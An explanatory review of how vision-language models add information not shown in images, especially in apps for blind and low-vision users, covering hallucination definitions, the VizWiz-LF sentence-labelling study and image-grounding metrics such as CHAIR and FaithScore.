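# When Multimodal Models Say More Than the Image Shows: Outside Information and Hallucination in Answers About Pictures

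## What it means for an answer to go beyond the image

A vision-language model (VLM), sometimes called a multimodal large language model, takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use VLMs to caption photos, read labels and menus, and answer questions about whatever is in front of a camera. Their answers often include information that isn't in the picture. Huh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People*, found that GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023, would identify a frozen food in a photo and then add where the food came from and a popular recipe for it. Some of these additions are true and welcome and others are false, and the user may have no way to tell which are which.

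### How a VLM produces an answer

*From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026), a textbook on these models, divides a VLM into an image encoder, a language model and a mechanism that connects them. The encoder turns pixels into vectors, which are lists of numbers. A common design cuts the image into square patches. For example, a 224-by-224-pixel image becomes 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels. It converts each patch into a vector and runs the vectors through a transformer, the type of neural network that language models also use, which adjusts each vector based on the others. The output is a sequence of "visual tokens". The connecting mechanism gives the language model access to these tokens, either by placing them before the user's text or by adding layers that let the model draw on them as it writes.

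The language model writes the answer one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. With *v* for the visual tokens, *q* for the user's question and *t*₁ … *t*ₙ for the tokens of the answer:

p(t₁, …, tₙ | v, q) = ∏ᵢ p(tᵢ | t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁, v, q)

The image appears in this formula only as one of the things that condition the next token. The question is another, and so are the words the model has already written. Behind the function p itself sits everything the language model absorbed from its training text, which Vo calls "rich world knowledge". All of these influences end up in a single probability, and what comes out is plain text. A word that came from a patch of the image looks exactly like a word that the model would have produced with the lens cap on. (What tips the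 balance between them is a separate matter, and a complicated one.)

### Who asks, and through what

Blind and low-vision (BLV) people have more reason than most to ask a VLM questions. Be My AI is a feature of Be My Eyes, an app that also connects its users with sighted volunteers. It runs on OpenAI's GPT model. According to Be My Eyes' *Be My AI Image to text assistance*, users take a picture, hear a description, and can then tap "Ask more" to ask a question or send a picture from another angle. The model generates its reply word by word, but the app waits until the reply is complete before showing it, so that a screen reader can read it in one go. Microsoft's *Seeing AI* is a free app that narrates the user's surroundings and helps with reading mail, identifying products and describing photos. Microsoft's *Seeing AI app launches on Android* lists the app's generative features, including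 a "more info" button that produces a much fuller description than the default summary. Newer apps are not limited to single photos. Rizk, Fahmy and Ezz (2026), in *Blind Egyptian entrepreneur's AI app helps others 'see' the world*, reported on ScribeMe, which can give running commentary through Meta's camera glasses and has thousands of users across 140 countries.

In *Say It My Way*, Zamiri Zeraati, Cao and colleagues (2026) collected 418 Be My AI interactions from 11 blind users. The app did not let users attach a question to the first photo, so they always received a general description before they could say what they wanted. Replies were more than ten times as long as the users' own input, which left a lot of room for material they hadn't asked for.

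Much of what people photograph is food. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information*, Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave 20 blind and low-vision people an app modelled on Seeing AI for two weeks in late 2024. Participants used it to check whether a sausage was done, whether pomegranates looked ripe, how much sugar a serving contained and how long to cook things.

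### Five sentences about a lasagne

In an example made up for illustration, a user shares a photo of a frozen lasagne box and asks what it is. The upper half of the photo is sharp and the lower half is blurred. The answer is five sentences long. No model produced the photo or the answer.

| | Sentence in the answer | Where the claim comes from | What would settle whether it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
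| 1 | This is a box of frozen spinach lasagne. | Visible: the product name is legible | Looking at the photo |
| 2 | The label is green. | Visible | Looking at the photo |
| 3 | It probably serves two. | Inference from the apparent size of the box | The serving count on the box itself |
| 4 | Lasagne comes from Emilia-Romagna. | Outside information | A reference work on Italian food |
| 5 | Bake it at 190 °C for 45 minutes. | Outside information, though it sounds like the label | The maker's instructions on the box itself |

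A *visible claim* is a claim that a person can check by looking at the image, including any text in it. An *inference* is a claim that the image makes likely but does not show. *Outside information* is general knowledge, or any fact that the image does not contain.

A sentence in any of these categories can be true or false. If the label is blue, sentence 2 is a false visible claim. If the box holds four portions, sentence 3 is a fair but wrong inference. Sentence 4 is outside information that most cookbooks would support, though Naples might have a rival claim. "Lasagne comes from Portugal" would also be outside information, but with no support. A checker can use the source of a claim to decide where to look for evidence, but still has to check the claim, whether or not it is about the picture.

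Sentence 5 is the most worrying. Frozen-food boxes nearly always give a temperature and a time in this form, but the photo doesn't show the part of the box where they would be, so the model cannot have read them. It can only produce the figures that usually follow the words "frozen lasagne", and it states them in the same flat tone as the product name, which it did read. Hardly anyone would mistake sentence 4's remark about Emilia-Romagna for a transcription, and it would stay just as true if the user picked up another brand. The right cooking instructions, however, may differ between brands, because a deeper tray or a thicker product needs longer. Sentence 5 may be perfectly sound as rough advice about frozen lasagne in general, but it is a guess about what this manufacturer printed, and the listener has no cue to hear it as one. A sighted cook could turn the box over and check, but a blind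 cook is asking the model because they can't do that.

In the diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, which used a GPT-4o version from August 2024, 91.8% of the one-sentence opening descriptions contained only information supported by visual evidence. The model did much worse on questions about text. Of 156 requests to read text or graphics, 54 (34.6%) got an answer that was wholly or partly false, and typical errors included wrong cooking times, temperatures and portion sizes. The model sometimes declined to read things, mostly because it classed the content as sensitive, but when text was unreadable it tended to give a confident-sounding answer anyway. The researchers graded whether answers were correct, not how the errors arose, so a wrong cooking time could be a misread digit or a figure from general knowledge, and the person cooking could not tell which. GPT-4o is now an old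 model, and the error rate may well have changed.

Photos that miss the crucial text are common, though, and better models do not prevent them. Zamiri Zeraati and colleagues describe a woman who wanted the directions for a razor. She took three pictures of the box, never got the instructions into the frame, and gave up. Be My Eyes' *Using Be My AI* tells users that the app will request another picture if the first is out of focus, which would be the right response to the lasagne box. The same page warns them not to use the app for scanning medicines or reading dosages. An oven setting is a milder case of the same problem, because it is also a specific number printed on a package, and a model can easily supply a typical number instead.

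### Descriptions that were never purely visual

The distinction between what a picture shows and what someone adds to it is much older than VLMs. Hodosh, Young and Hockenmaier (2013), in *Framing Image Description as a Ranking Task*, took it from research on image libraries, where cataloguers had long had to decide what to record about a photograph. *Conceptual* descriptions identify the scene, the people and things in it, and what they are doing. *Perceptual* descriptions cover low-level properties, such as dominant colours or whether the image is a drawing. *Non-visual* descriptions give background that the image alone cannot provide, such as when or where it was taken.

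Hodosh and colleagues wanted conceptual descriptions to train and test their systems on, but found the web a poor source. In a random sample of 100 captions from a large collection of Flickr photos, 67 contained information that could not be obtained from the image, such as the names of people or places. They explained this with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxims of conversation, which say roughly that speakers should be relevant and as informative as needed, but no more. A person who captions a photo for people who can see it has no reason to tell them what it shows. So the researchers hired crowd workers, gave them no context for the pictures, and asked for five descriptions of each of 8,000 images.

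*Concadia* (Kreiss, Fang and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of text by their purpose. A *description* replaces an image for someone who can't see it, while a *caption* adds information to an image the reader can see. The dataset contains 96,918 Wikipedia images that have both. For example, one picture in the article on bananas has a description that mentions a grocery store and several bunches of bananas, and a caption explaining that the Cavendish is the main variety in world trade. Across the dataset, captions contained more proper nouns and descriptions contained more adjectives. From a sample of 10,000 articles, Kreiss and colleagues estimated that about 91% of Wikipedia's images had a caption but only 6% had a description, and some of those descriptions consisted of the words "alt text".

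Kreiss and colleagues point to evidence that blind and low-vision readers want outside facts as well as descriptions. For a photo of politicians in a news story, they want the names and what is going on as well as the visible scene. Whether a sentence is meant to replace the picture or to supplement it is therefore a separate question from whether its content is visible. In the lasagne answer, sentences 1 and 2 stand in for the picture and sentence 4 is a caption, but the user, who has only the text, hears them as one continuous answer.

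### "Not in the image" and "hallucinated"

Researchers call a model's fluent but unfounded statements *hallucinations*, but they disagree about what counts. The disagreement matters most for sentences like 4 and 5.

The earliest work on images covered only objects. In 2018, Rohrbach and colleagues introduced CHAIR, a metric that looks for objects a caption mentions but the image lacks. In 2023, Li and colleagues introduced POPE, which asks a model yes-or-no questions about whether a given object is present. If the lasagne answer had mentioned a nonexistent fork beside the box, both methods could have caught it. Neither checks claims about Emilia-Romagna or the oven. *Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also covers wrong attributes, relationships and interpretations of visible things, but it still tests whether the model got the picture right, so a VLM could do very well on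 such measures even if it invented every cooking time it gave.

Mickus, Savelli and colleagues (2026) take a strict view in *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?*, counting any factual claim that the image cannot verify as a hallucination, even if it is true. They built a set of 20,000 answers in four languages, in which annotators marked the exact words that were hallucinated. Their guidelines tell annotators to mark "a beach in Thailand" when the image shows a generic tropical beach, but not "a street in Paris" when the Eiffel Tower stands behind the street. Under this rule sentence 4 is a hallucination, and so is sentence 5, even if the figures happen to match the box. Sentence 3 is harder to classify. The paper treats expressions of uncertainty as desirable and exempts them, but the guidelines also tell annotators to judge the underlying claim, so whether "serves two" is a hallucination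 would depend on whether the box looks like a meal for two.

This strict rule is practical because an annotator can apply it using only the image, without researching Italian regional cooking. But the marks do not separate true additions from false ones, so training a system to avoid them would remove the true sentence about Emilia-Romagna along with the bad oven setting.

Research on text distinguishes intrinsic from extrinsic hallucination, but papers define the terms differently. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the pair through work on machine translation and summarization, where an *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source document and an *extrinsic* one is a statement that the source cannot verify, though it may be true. With the photo as the source, "the label is red" would be intrinsic and sentences 4 and 5 extrinsic. *Theoretical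 Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same definitions and allows that extrinsic additions may be acceptable, or even required, in open-ended dialogue if they introduce no false facts. But *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) defines an extrinsic hallucination as information that is not grounded in the model's *training data*, and an intrinsic one as output that contradicts "or oversteps" the input. The fact about Emilia-Romagna is surely in the training data and oversteps a photo of a box, so it is extrinsic under the earlier definition and, on a literal reading, intrinsic under this one. Anyone comparing two reported rates of extrinsic hallucination should check the definitions first.

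Liu and colleagues propose a way out, which is to make evaluators state what they are checking against. An evaluator specifies a reference world *W* (what is true for the purposes of the test), what part of it is relevant to the input *x*, and a policy *P* for settling conflicts between sources. Each claim *c* in the answer then comes out as true, false or unknown, and the answer hallucinates if and only if at least one claim is false:

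∃ c ∈ C(y) such that T_{W,P}(x, c) = false

where *C(y)* is the set of claims in the answer *y*. A claim that nobody can evaluate stays "unknown" and does not count as a hallucination by default. Hedges stay attached to their claims, so "probably serves two" is a statement about likelihood and falls outside the definition unless the model commits to something testable, such as a 70% chance. This is close to the opposite of what Mickus and colleagues told their annotators. Liu and colleagues present their definition as covering the earlier ones, which seems a little generous: an unsupported but true sentence, which the summarization researchers did count, comes out as unknown here unless the evaluator adds a rule that whatever the source omits is false.

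The framework does show the problem with sentence 5, which is that the status of the baking instruction depends on the choice of *W*. If *W* is only the photo, the instruction is unknown, because the blurred print neither confirms nor refutes it. If *W* is general knowledge about frozen food, the instruction is probably true. The user cares about the box on the kitchen counter, and if *W* is that box, with its small print legible, the instruction is true or false depending on two numbers that the camera did not capture.

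It helps to use two separate terms when judging answers. A claim is *grounded* if the image supports it, and *ungrounded* otherwise. *Hallucination* is best reserved for content stated as fact that neither the image nor the world supports. Sentence 4 is ungrounded but not a hallucination. Sentence 5 is ungrounded whatever is printed on the box, and if the maker's instructions call for 200 °C and an hour, it is also a hallucination as a statement about this lasagne.

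## Sorting the sentences of an answer by source

Checking an answer requires knowing which parts of it the photo could confirm. Huh and colleagues developed a procedure for this when they built VizWiz-LF, a dataset of 4,200 long answers to questions from blind and low-vision people. They split each answer into sentences and labeled each sentence by the source of its information and by its role in the answer.

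### The dataset and its labels

The questions come from VizWiz, an older collection of photos that blind people took and the questions they asked about them. Crowd workers had answered those questions in about 36 seconds each, usually with a word or two. Huh and colleagues drew 2,500 photo-and-question pairs at random, dropped questions that were incomplete or about the VizWiz service itself, and sorted the rest into four types: identifying an object, describing one, reading text, and everything else. They took 150 of each type, 600 in all. They kept the blurry and dark photos to see what experts and models would do with them.

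They then hired 20 people experienced in describing images for blind people, who spent about four minutes on each answer. Six models from 2023 answered the same questions: GPT-4V, Gemini 1.0 Pro Vision, LLaVA-1.5, Qwen-VL-Chat, BLIP-2 and InstructBLIP. The experts' answers averaged 41 words, GPT-4V's 73 and Gemini's 16.

Three of the researchers read 100 sample answers and derived the categories from what they found. They set out to record what each sentence was doing, and added the source labels when they saw that answers were going beyond the image. There are three sources:

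| Source | What the sentence provides | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Image content | Visual information about what is in the picture, including text | "You are holding a pink bottle." |
| Image quality | Visual information about how good the picture is | The image is "quite blurry and the details are not clear" |
| External information | General knowledge or facts that the image does not contain | "Expiration date is typically located near the top or side of the bottle" |

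A sentence can have several sources or none. An offer to try again with a clearer picture, for instance, has none. Each sentence also gets up to three of eight functional roles:

| Role | What the sentence does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | Tells users what their photo seems to show | The photo "appears to be a carton of chocolate soymilk" |
| Answer | Responds to what the user asked, rightly or wrongly | "It expires in September 2015." |
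| Answer failure | States an inability to answer | "The expiration date is not visible in this photo." |
| Auxiliary information | Adds something not directly related to the question | The milk container holds 8 fluid ounces |
| Auxiliary failure | States an inability to give such an extra | "I cannot provide nutritional information due to the blur." |
| Explanation | Gives the reasoning behind a statement | There are soybeans in the image, so this is probably soymilk |
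| Suggestion | Advises the user to retake the photo or try something else | A clearer image might help |
| Miscellaneous | Adds nothing new | "I'm happy to assist you" |

Auxiliary information is easy to confuse with external information. The volume of the milk container is auxiliary because the user asked about something else, but it comes from the image, so it is not external. In another example from the paper, a user asks the model to read a label, and the model adds that pectin is a thickening agent from fruit. That sentence is both auxiliary and external. If someone asks how to make a boxed cake and the photo shows only the front of the box, the answer itself has to be external.

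Five of the researchers labelled 180 answers (522 sentences) by hand, with three people working on each answer. They had the photo as well as the question and the text. Their agreement on sources was high, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.87 according to the paper's main text and 0.81 according to its appendix. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect.) For roles, kappa was 0.76. GPT-4 labelled the remaining 4,020 answers, using a prompt with the definitions and eight worked examples.

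Measured against the majority view of the human annotators, GPT-4 scored an F1 of 0.77 for external information, much lower than its 0.95 for image content. F1 combines precision (the share of the classifier's labels that were right) with recall (the share of the annotators' labels that it found). If the two were equal for external information, about 23% of the sentences GPT-4 marked as external were not, and it missed about 23% of those that were.

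Human annotators also agreed least about external information, out of the three sources. The appendix gives a score of 0.77 for comparing each annotator with the majority and 0.88 for comparing annotators with each other. The first score should be higher, since each annotator helps to make up the majority, so the two rows in the table are probably swapped. If so, GPT-4's 0.77 should be compared with a human score of 0.88.

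### How often answers contain outside information

The table gives the percentage of answers in which GPT-4 or the annotators marked at least one sentence as external. The "unanswerable" questions are the 230 out of 600 that most of the original crowd workers called unanswerable or unsuitable, though the experts later answered 99 of them. The last column is the average of the other two, weighted by the number of questions, so for GPT-4V it is (370 × 45 + 230 × 55) / 600, or about 49.

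| Who answered | Answerable questions (%) | Unanswerable questions (%) | All 600 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 12 | 25 | 17 |
| GPT-4V | 45 | 55 | 49 |
| Gemini | 16 | 24 | 19 |
| LLaVA | 15 | 33 | 22 |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 8 | 20 | 13 |
| BLIP-2 | 6 | 17 | 10 |
| InstructBLIP | 12 | 35 | 21 |

GPT-4V included outside information in about half of its answers, while the experts and the other models did so in 10% to 22% of theirs. Answer length explains some of this gap. An answer counts if it contains even one external sentence, and GPT-4V's answers were more than four times as long as Gemini's, so they had more chances to include one.

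The appendix has enough data to adjust for answer length for at least three of the sources. External information made up 26.5% of all source labels on GPT-4V's answers (about 656 labels), 16.5% on Gemini's (180) and 8.8% on the experts' (177). Per hundred words, that is roughly 1.5 external labels for GPT-4V, 1.8 for Gemini and 0.7 for the experts. GPT-4V has the highest share of external labels but Gemini has slightly more per word, so it's hard to say which model was more likely to bring in outside facts. The experts are lowest on both measures.

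The experts added auxiliary information almost as often as GPT-4V did, in about 50% of their answers compared with 56%. But only 17% of the experts' answers contained anything external, so in at least a third of their answers the additions came entirely from the photo. Asked about the colour of a T-shirt, for example, an expert might also mention its logo. When GPT-4V added auxiliary information, it was much more likely to include something from outside the photo.

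In the frozen-food example, the user asked only what kind of food it was, but GPT-4V also described the food's origin and a popular recipe. By the definitions, both additions are auxiliary in role and external in source. If the user had asked what to cook with the food, the recipe would have been an answer, but its source would still have been external. Huh and colleagues counted such sentences but did not check whether they were true, so their study doesn't show whether the origin was right or the recipe would have worked.

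### More outside information when the photo settles less

All the humans and models in the table used outside information more often on unanswerable questions. The share doubled for the experts and nearly tripled for InstructBLIP. This looks alarming because the photo is least useful for correcting a wrong guess on these questions.

Much of the extra outside information that the experts and GPT-4V gave for unanswerable questions could be helpful advice. The codebook's own example of external information, about where expiration dates usually are, would help someone whose photo has missed the date. The experts made a suggestion in 27% of their answers to unanswerable questions, compared with 6% for answerable ones. GPT-4V made one in 63%, compared with 35%.

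That explanation doesn't work for InstructBLIP. It used outside information in 35% of its answers to unanswerable questions but made suggestions in only 5%, so at least 30% of those answers included outside information without a suggestion. It also attempted an answer 90% of the time. LLaVA's figures are similar but less extreme, with outside information in 33%, suggestions in 15% and an attempted answer in 87%. Both models may well have used general knowledge when the photo didn't provide the answer, though the published percentages don't show which sentences did this.

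Some of the questions also required information from outside the image. Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles (2025), in *Guiding Multimodal Large Language Models*, reviewed the same 600 questions and removed 17 as spam or unrelated to the photo, including one that asked which ocean has the most hurricanes. Even if the crowd workers had marked all 17 unanswerable, those questions would account for only about 7 percentage points of the unanswerable column. The gap between the two columns is larger than that for every source, though only slightly for Gemini.

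### The lasagne answer, and where the sorting fails

The made-up answer about the half-blurred lasagne box is a useful test of the scheme. Its labels follow the codebook's definitions, and GPT-4 might assign different ones.

| | Sentence | Source | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | This is a box of frozen spinach lasagne. | Image content | Confirmation, answer |
| 2 | The label is green. | Image content | Auxiliary |
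| 3 | It probably serves two. | Unclear | Auxiliary |
| 4 | Lasagne comes from Emilia-Romagna. | External information | Auxiliary |
| 5 | Bake it at 190 °C for 45 minutes. | External information, but only a labeller with the photo could tell | Auxiliary |

No sentence gets the image-quality label, even though the most useful information for this user would have been that part of the box was out of focus. Comments on image quality appeared in 67% of GPT-4V's answers to unanswerable questions and 6% of Gemini's.

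The most serious weakness is that the GPT-4 classifier received only the question and the sentences of the answer, while the human annotators could also look at the photo. The classifier can only judge whether a sentence sounds like outside information, and the oven settings in the baking instruction sound like something printed on a box. Suppose another user photographs the same box with the instructions in focus and gets the same five sentences. The baking instruction now comes from the image, but the classifier's input hasn't changed, so it has no basis for giving the instruction a different label.

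A case from the dataset shows how this could distort the counts. A user asked for the expiration date on some non-dairy cheese. The expert wrote that the date wasn't visible, and GPT-4V answered that the photo was too blurry, but Gemini answered "06 05 2023". VizWiz came out in 2018, so the photo is at least five years older than that date, and Gemini almost certainly didn't read it off the package. A classifier without the photo would still most likely label the date as image content, because a date on a package is text in the image. The percentages for outside information therefore probably leave out many details that a model appeared to read from the image but supplied from general patterns.

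In the appendix, GPT-4V scored 0.72 on external information as the classifier, slightly worse than text-only GPT-4. If the researchers gave it the photos, the photos didn't help a model of that generation. Giving the photo to a current model is the obvious fix and might work much better, but someone would have to compare its labels with human labels again.

"It probably serves two" is also hard to label, but because there is no category for inference. The worked examples in the prompt don't settle where to put it, since it slightly resembles three that are labelled differently. An inference that a bottle probably holds mustard sauce, based on the liquid's golden-brown colour, is labelled as image content and image quality. A warning that a count of video games on a shelf may miss some hidden behind the front row gets no source. An estimate of the size of a can of beans, based on the usual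 size of such products, gets all three labels.

Mickus and colleagues ran into this problem when they designed their own labels for hallucinated text. Whether a reader can infer something from an image depends partly on the reader's background, and they decided against a separate category for such cases. The captioning paper *BalCapRL* (2026) offers a more usable test. A claim passes if it is true and a person could point either to the thing itself in the image or to visible evidence that justifies the claim with ordinary world knowledge. Puddles justify "the road is wet", and scaffolding justifies "the building is under construction", but "they are a family" fails without unusually strong evidence. For the lasagne, evaluators would have to decide whether the apparent size of a box is enough evidence for two servings, and they might still disagree, but about that specific question. When sorting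 an answer, it would be better to record the two ways of passing separately, since a user may want to treat a deduction with more caution than a direct reading of the image.

A sentence can also be too large a unit. The classifier's prompt gives one sentence as an example of both image content and external information. The sentence identifies a vehicle as a utility service truck and adds that contractors and maintenance departments commonly use such trucks. Both labels are accurate, but they don't show which part of the sentence each applies to. If the vehicle is really an ambulance, the part about the image is wrong, while the remark about utility trucks is still true.

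*Painting with Words* (2025) avoids this by breaking captions into the smallest pieces of information that make sense on their own, then having a language model mark each piece as descriptive of the image or not. The truck sentence would become two claims. That seems right for checking, although "non-descriptive" is broader than "external" and could include a caption's stylistic flourishes. *Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which covers video as well as images, starts with whole sentences and exempts one from checking only if it consists entirely of things like general knowledge, reasoning or opinion. The truck sentence would be checked, but the sentence about Emilia-Romagna would not, and neither would a false sentence placing the origin of lasagne in Portugal.

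That last example applies to VizWiz-LF too, because none of its labels indicate whether a sentence is true. The instructions tell the classifier to label answers as answers even when they are incorrect. When one user asked for the make and model of a car, the expert described a white Chrysler, GPT-4V suggested a Chevrolet Corvette, and Gemini named a Chevrolet Cavalier and gave a licence plate number. At most one is right, but all three identifications count as image content. Huh and colleagues suggested fact-checking methods for the external sentences.

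### What is known about newer models

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated this count for newer models answering questions about photographs. The 49% figure comes from one late-2023 model, GPT-4V, so it can't be taken as a rate for VLMs in general.

Gonzalez Penuela, Arias-Russi and Capriles ran a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on VizWiz-LF photos to test whether giving it questions that other users had asked about similar photos made its descriptions more useful. On 92 photos, the added questions raised the share of accurate descriptions from 63.0% to 76.1%. The researchers did not sort the content by source. They also warn that most current models have probably seen the VizWiz photos in training, which a repeat of the 2024 count would need to take into account. Mickus and colleagues tested recent open models, including Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, but their labels don't distinguish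 true outside facts from invented details, so the missing percentage can't be calculated from their data either.

In the closest recent measurement, *Chart-Supported or Model-Supplied?*, Eliza and Rahman (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Llama 4 Scout to describe 102 charts for blind and low-vision readers and to label each of their own claims. DIRECT meant that the material they had received supported the claim, DERIVED meant that they had calculated, compared or inferred something from it, and SPECULATIVE meant that the claim came from general knowledge. The last name is unfortunate, since it also covers well-established facts drawn from general knowledge.

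The models produced 17,755 labels across 1,224 descriptions. In the section of each description about the data's real-world significance, 73.9% of the claims were SPECULATIVE, compared with 13.8% in the section on what the chart was and where it came from. These figures are not comparable with the 49% for GPT-4V, because they count claims instead of answers and because the prompt explicitly asked the models to explain why the data mattered and who was affected. They do show that the amount of outside information depends strongly on the request.

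The results also weakly resemble the VizWiz-LF pattern. When the researchers added data tables, captions and similar material to the chart image, GPT-5.4's share of SPECULATIVE claims fell by 6.2 percentage points. For the other two models, the change was too small to be sure of.

Nobody validated the models' labels against the evidence, and there is reason to doubt them. When Eliza and Rahman compared the numbers in DIRECT claims with the underlying chart data they had, only 77.5% matched. Some mismatches were harmless. For example, a scatterplot showed 342 penguins while its source table had 344 rows, because two rows lacked measurements. The check could also miss errors, because a matching number could be attached to the wrong category.

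One chart in the study showed a line rising steeply after 2008, with no title and a vertical axis labelled only "count". GPT-5.4 replied that the chart did not show what was being counted. Llama 4 Scout suggested the spread of Web 2.0, among other things. Gemini 3.5 Flash correctly identified the line as the number of unemployed people in the United States. This information must have come from outside the chart, but Gemini labelled it DERIVED, as if it came from the axes. When the prompt mentioned that further information about the chart existed but had been withheld, Gemini made the same identification but labelled it SPECULATIVE.

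## Checking visible claims and outside claims

A reader can check an answer's visible claims against the photo, but needs other evidence to check its outside claims. Most measures for scoring answers about images check only the visible claims, so a model can score well even if what it adds about history, recipes or cooking times is wrong.

The evidence for an outside claim is usually text, such as an encyclopedia or a manufacturer's instructions, but sometimes it is another picture. *Beyond Entity Recognition* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) devotes a third of its 30,000-question test to facts that people record mostly in images, such as what someone wore at a particular event. A sharp photo of the back of the lasagne box would also be visual evidence.

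Many outside claims also depend on a visible one. To say when "this tower" opened, a model must identify the tower and then recall the date. Min, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Find the Clue, Not the Scene*, studied where this goes wrong in four recent models that write out their reasoning before they answer. They used 1,257 questions that refer to something only through its picture, and had a language model read each wrong answer and the reasoning behind it. On average, 76.3% of the wrong answers came from mistaking the thing in the picture for something else. When the researchers replaced the picture with the thing's name, the models got 84.9% of those questions right.

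A model can misidentify the tower in a picture and still give a correct date for the tower it named. Someone who looks up only the named tower will pass the answer. The checker first has to use the image to confirm that the model identified the right tower.

### Measures that use only the picture

The best-known early measure is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, defined one version that counts objects and one that counts sentences:

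CHAIRᵢ = (objects mentioned but absent from the image) / (all objects mentioned)

CHAIRₛ = (sentences that mention an absent object) / (all sentences)

A lower CHAIRᵢ score is better. One system in the paper captioned a photo "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench". The photo had no bench, so one of the caption's three objects was hallucinated and its CHAIRᵢ was 0.33. Yet this caption scored higher on CIDEr, a standard measure of how closely a caption resembles human-written ones, than a rival that left out the bench (0.87 versus 0.54). Training a system to maximise CIDEr could also increase hallucination. For one system, it raised the share of captions with a hallucinated object from 8.4% to 13.6%.

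To automate the count, Rohrbach and colleagues restricted it to 80 kinds of object from MSCOCO, a large collection of annotated photos. Their program converts plurals to singulars, uses a list of synonyms (a "player" counts as a person) and does not count a "hot dog" as a dog. To determine which objects are in each photo, it combines the annotators' object labels with captions written by people, because each source alone misses some objects.

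CHAIR can only check objects on a list drawn up in advance, a limitation that *Plausible May Not Be Faithful* (2022) also notes, so it is useless for the lasagne answer. Lasagne, spinach, boxes and labels are not among its 80 categories, so CHAIRᵢ comes out as zero divided by zero. If the last sentence had been "Bake it in the oven", the answer would get the worst possible score for reasonable cooking advice, because ovens are on the list and there is no oven in the photo. *Not Blind but Silenced* (2026) still uses CHAIR, applying it to detailed descriptions of up to 512 tokens, which can include much that a list of 80 objects doesn't cover.

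Jing, Li and colleagues (2023), in *FaithScore*, did away with the list. Their method has three steps:

1. ChatGPT splits the answer at punctuation marks and labels each piece as descriptive or analytical. Descriptive pieces say what is in the image. Analytical ones include reasoning and outside knowledge, and the method drops them at this point.
2. ChatGPT breaks the descriptive pieces into atomic facts, the smallest units that can be true or false on their own. These concern objects, relations, colours, counts or other attributes.
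3. A visual entailment model, which judges whether an image supports a statement, gives each fact a 1 or a 0.

With *n* atomic facts e₁ … eₙ and an image *I*, the score is their average:

FaithScore = (1/n) Σᵢ s(eᵢ, I)

The full formula also has a weight for each fact, but Jing and colleagues set all the weights to 1.

The first two sentences of the lasagne answer might yield four facts: the box holds lasagne, the lasagne is frozen, it contains spinach, and the label is green. All four are true, so the score is 4/4. Step 1 removes the sentence about Emilia-Romagna, and would also remove it if the region were replaced with Portugal.

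If ChatGPT labels the baking instruction analytical, the method ignores it. If ChatGPT labels it a reading of the package, the entailment model compares it with a photo in which that part of the package is blurred, and will probably find no support. The human annotators in the study followed a similar rule, marking content as hallucinated if it was missing from the image or contradicted it. Either way, the method does not check the instruction against what the maker recommends.

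More recent checks have kept the same basic design. *Atomic Visual Entailment* (2026) also breaks statements into atomic facts, and uses two newer models, Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3-8B. *Painting with Words* (2025) and *BalCapRL* (2026) refine how captions are split and deductions are treated. These refinements should help catch a wrong colour or an unjustified deduction, but they don't help with a recipe, because the evidence is still the photo.

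### Comparing an answer with a reference answer

Another common approach is to score the model's answer by its similarity to a reference answer written by a person. Huh and colleagues showed how this method treats added information by scoring 360 VizWiz-LF answers, written by GPT-4V, Gemini and human experts, against the crowd workers' original short answers.

Word-overlap measures reward an answer for containing the reference's words, and most also penalise it for containing others. A simple version is the F1 score:

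F1 = 2 × (words in common) / (words in the answer + words in the reference)

Suppose the reference for the lasagne photo is "spinach lasagne". The model's first sentence has eight words, including both of those, so it scores 4/10, or 0.40. The whole five-sentence answer has 28 words and scores 4/30, or 0.13. It scores lower because of the extra words, whether or not what they say is true. Changing Emilia-Romagna to Portugal leaves the score at 0.13, and so does correcting the oven temperature.

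By the same formula, an answer of GPT-4V's average length, 73 words, scores only about 0.05 if it contains both words of a two-word reference, even when every sentence in it is correct. GPT-4V's actual overlap score was 0.04. Huh and colleagues then used their sentence labels to keep only the sentences that answered the question, and compared those with the same references:

| Who answered | Whole answer | Answer sentences only |
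|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Experts | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Gemini | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Gemini's whole answers scored three times as high as those of people who describe images for a living, mostly because Gemini wrote less. Removing the extra sentences makes the three scores nearly equal.

Longer references helped too. GPT-4V's whole answers scored 0.22 against the experts' long answers, the same as Gemini's. But a long reference still includes only what one expert chose to mention, so a true remark that the expert left out still lowers the score.

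Huh and colleagues also tried LAVE, which uses GPT-4 to compare the answer with the reference. It was the only one of their four measures that correlated even moderately with human ratings. GPT-4V's answers scored 0.76 with and without the extra sentences. Additions therefore don't seem to lower the LAVE score, but the method doesn't seem to check them either, so a false one would probably go unnoticed.

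Huh and colleagues left the fact-checking of external sentences to future work. In *Beyond Generation*, Hossain (2025) built a small prototype along these lines for photos of landmarks. A VLM writes a caption, and a program picks out the names in it and looks them up in a hand-made knowledge graph, a network of facts such as "Lalbagh Fort, located in, Dhaka". The VLM then rewrites the caption using the facts that matched. On 100 images, this cut the number of hallucinated names and places by 31%, from 55 to 38.

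Hossain treated a name's absence from the graph as one sign of a hallucination. This is risky with a small graph, because a true statement about an obscure fort looks the same as an invented one. A larger reference source would reduce the problem, but it still wouldn't catch accurate facts about the wrong fort.

### Tests of factual answers about pictures

Several recent tests do check outside knowledge. They mostly ask for a particular fact and see whether the model gets it right.

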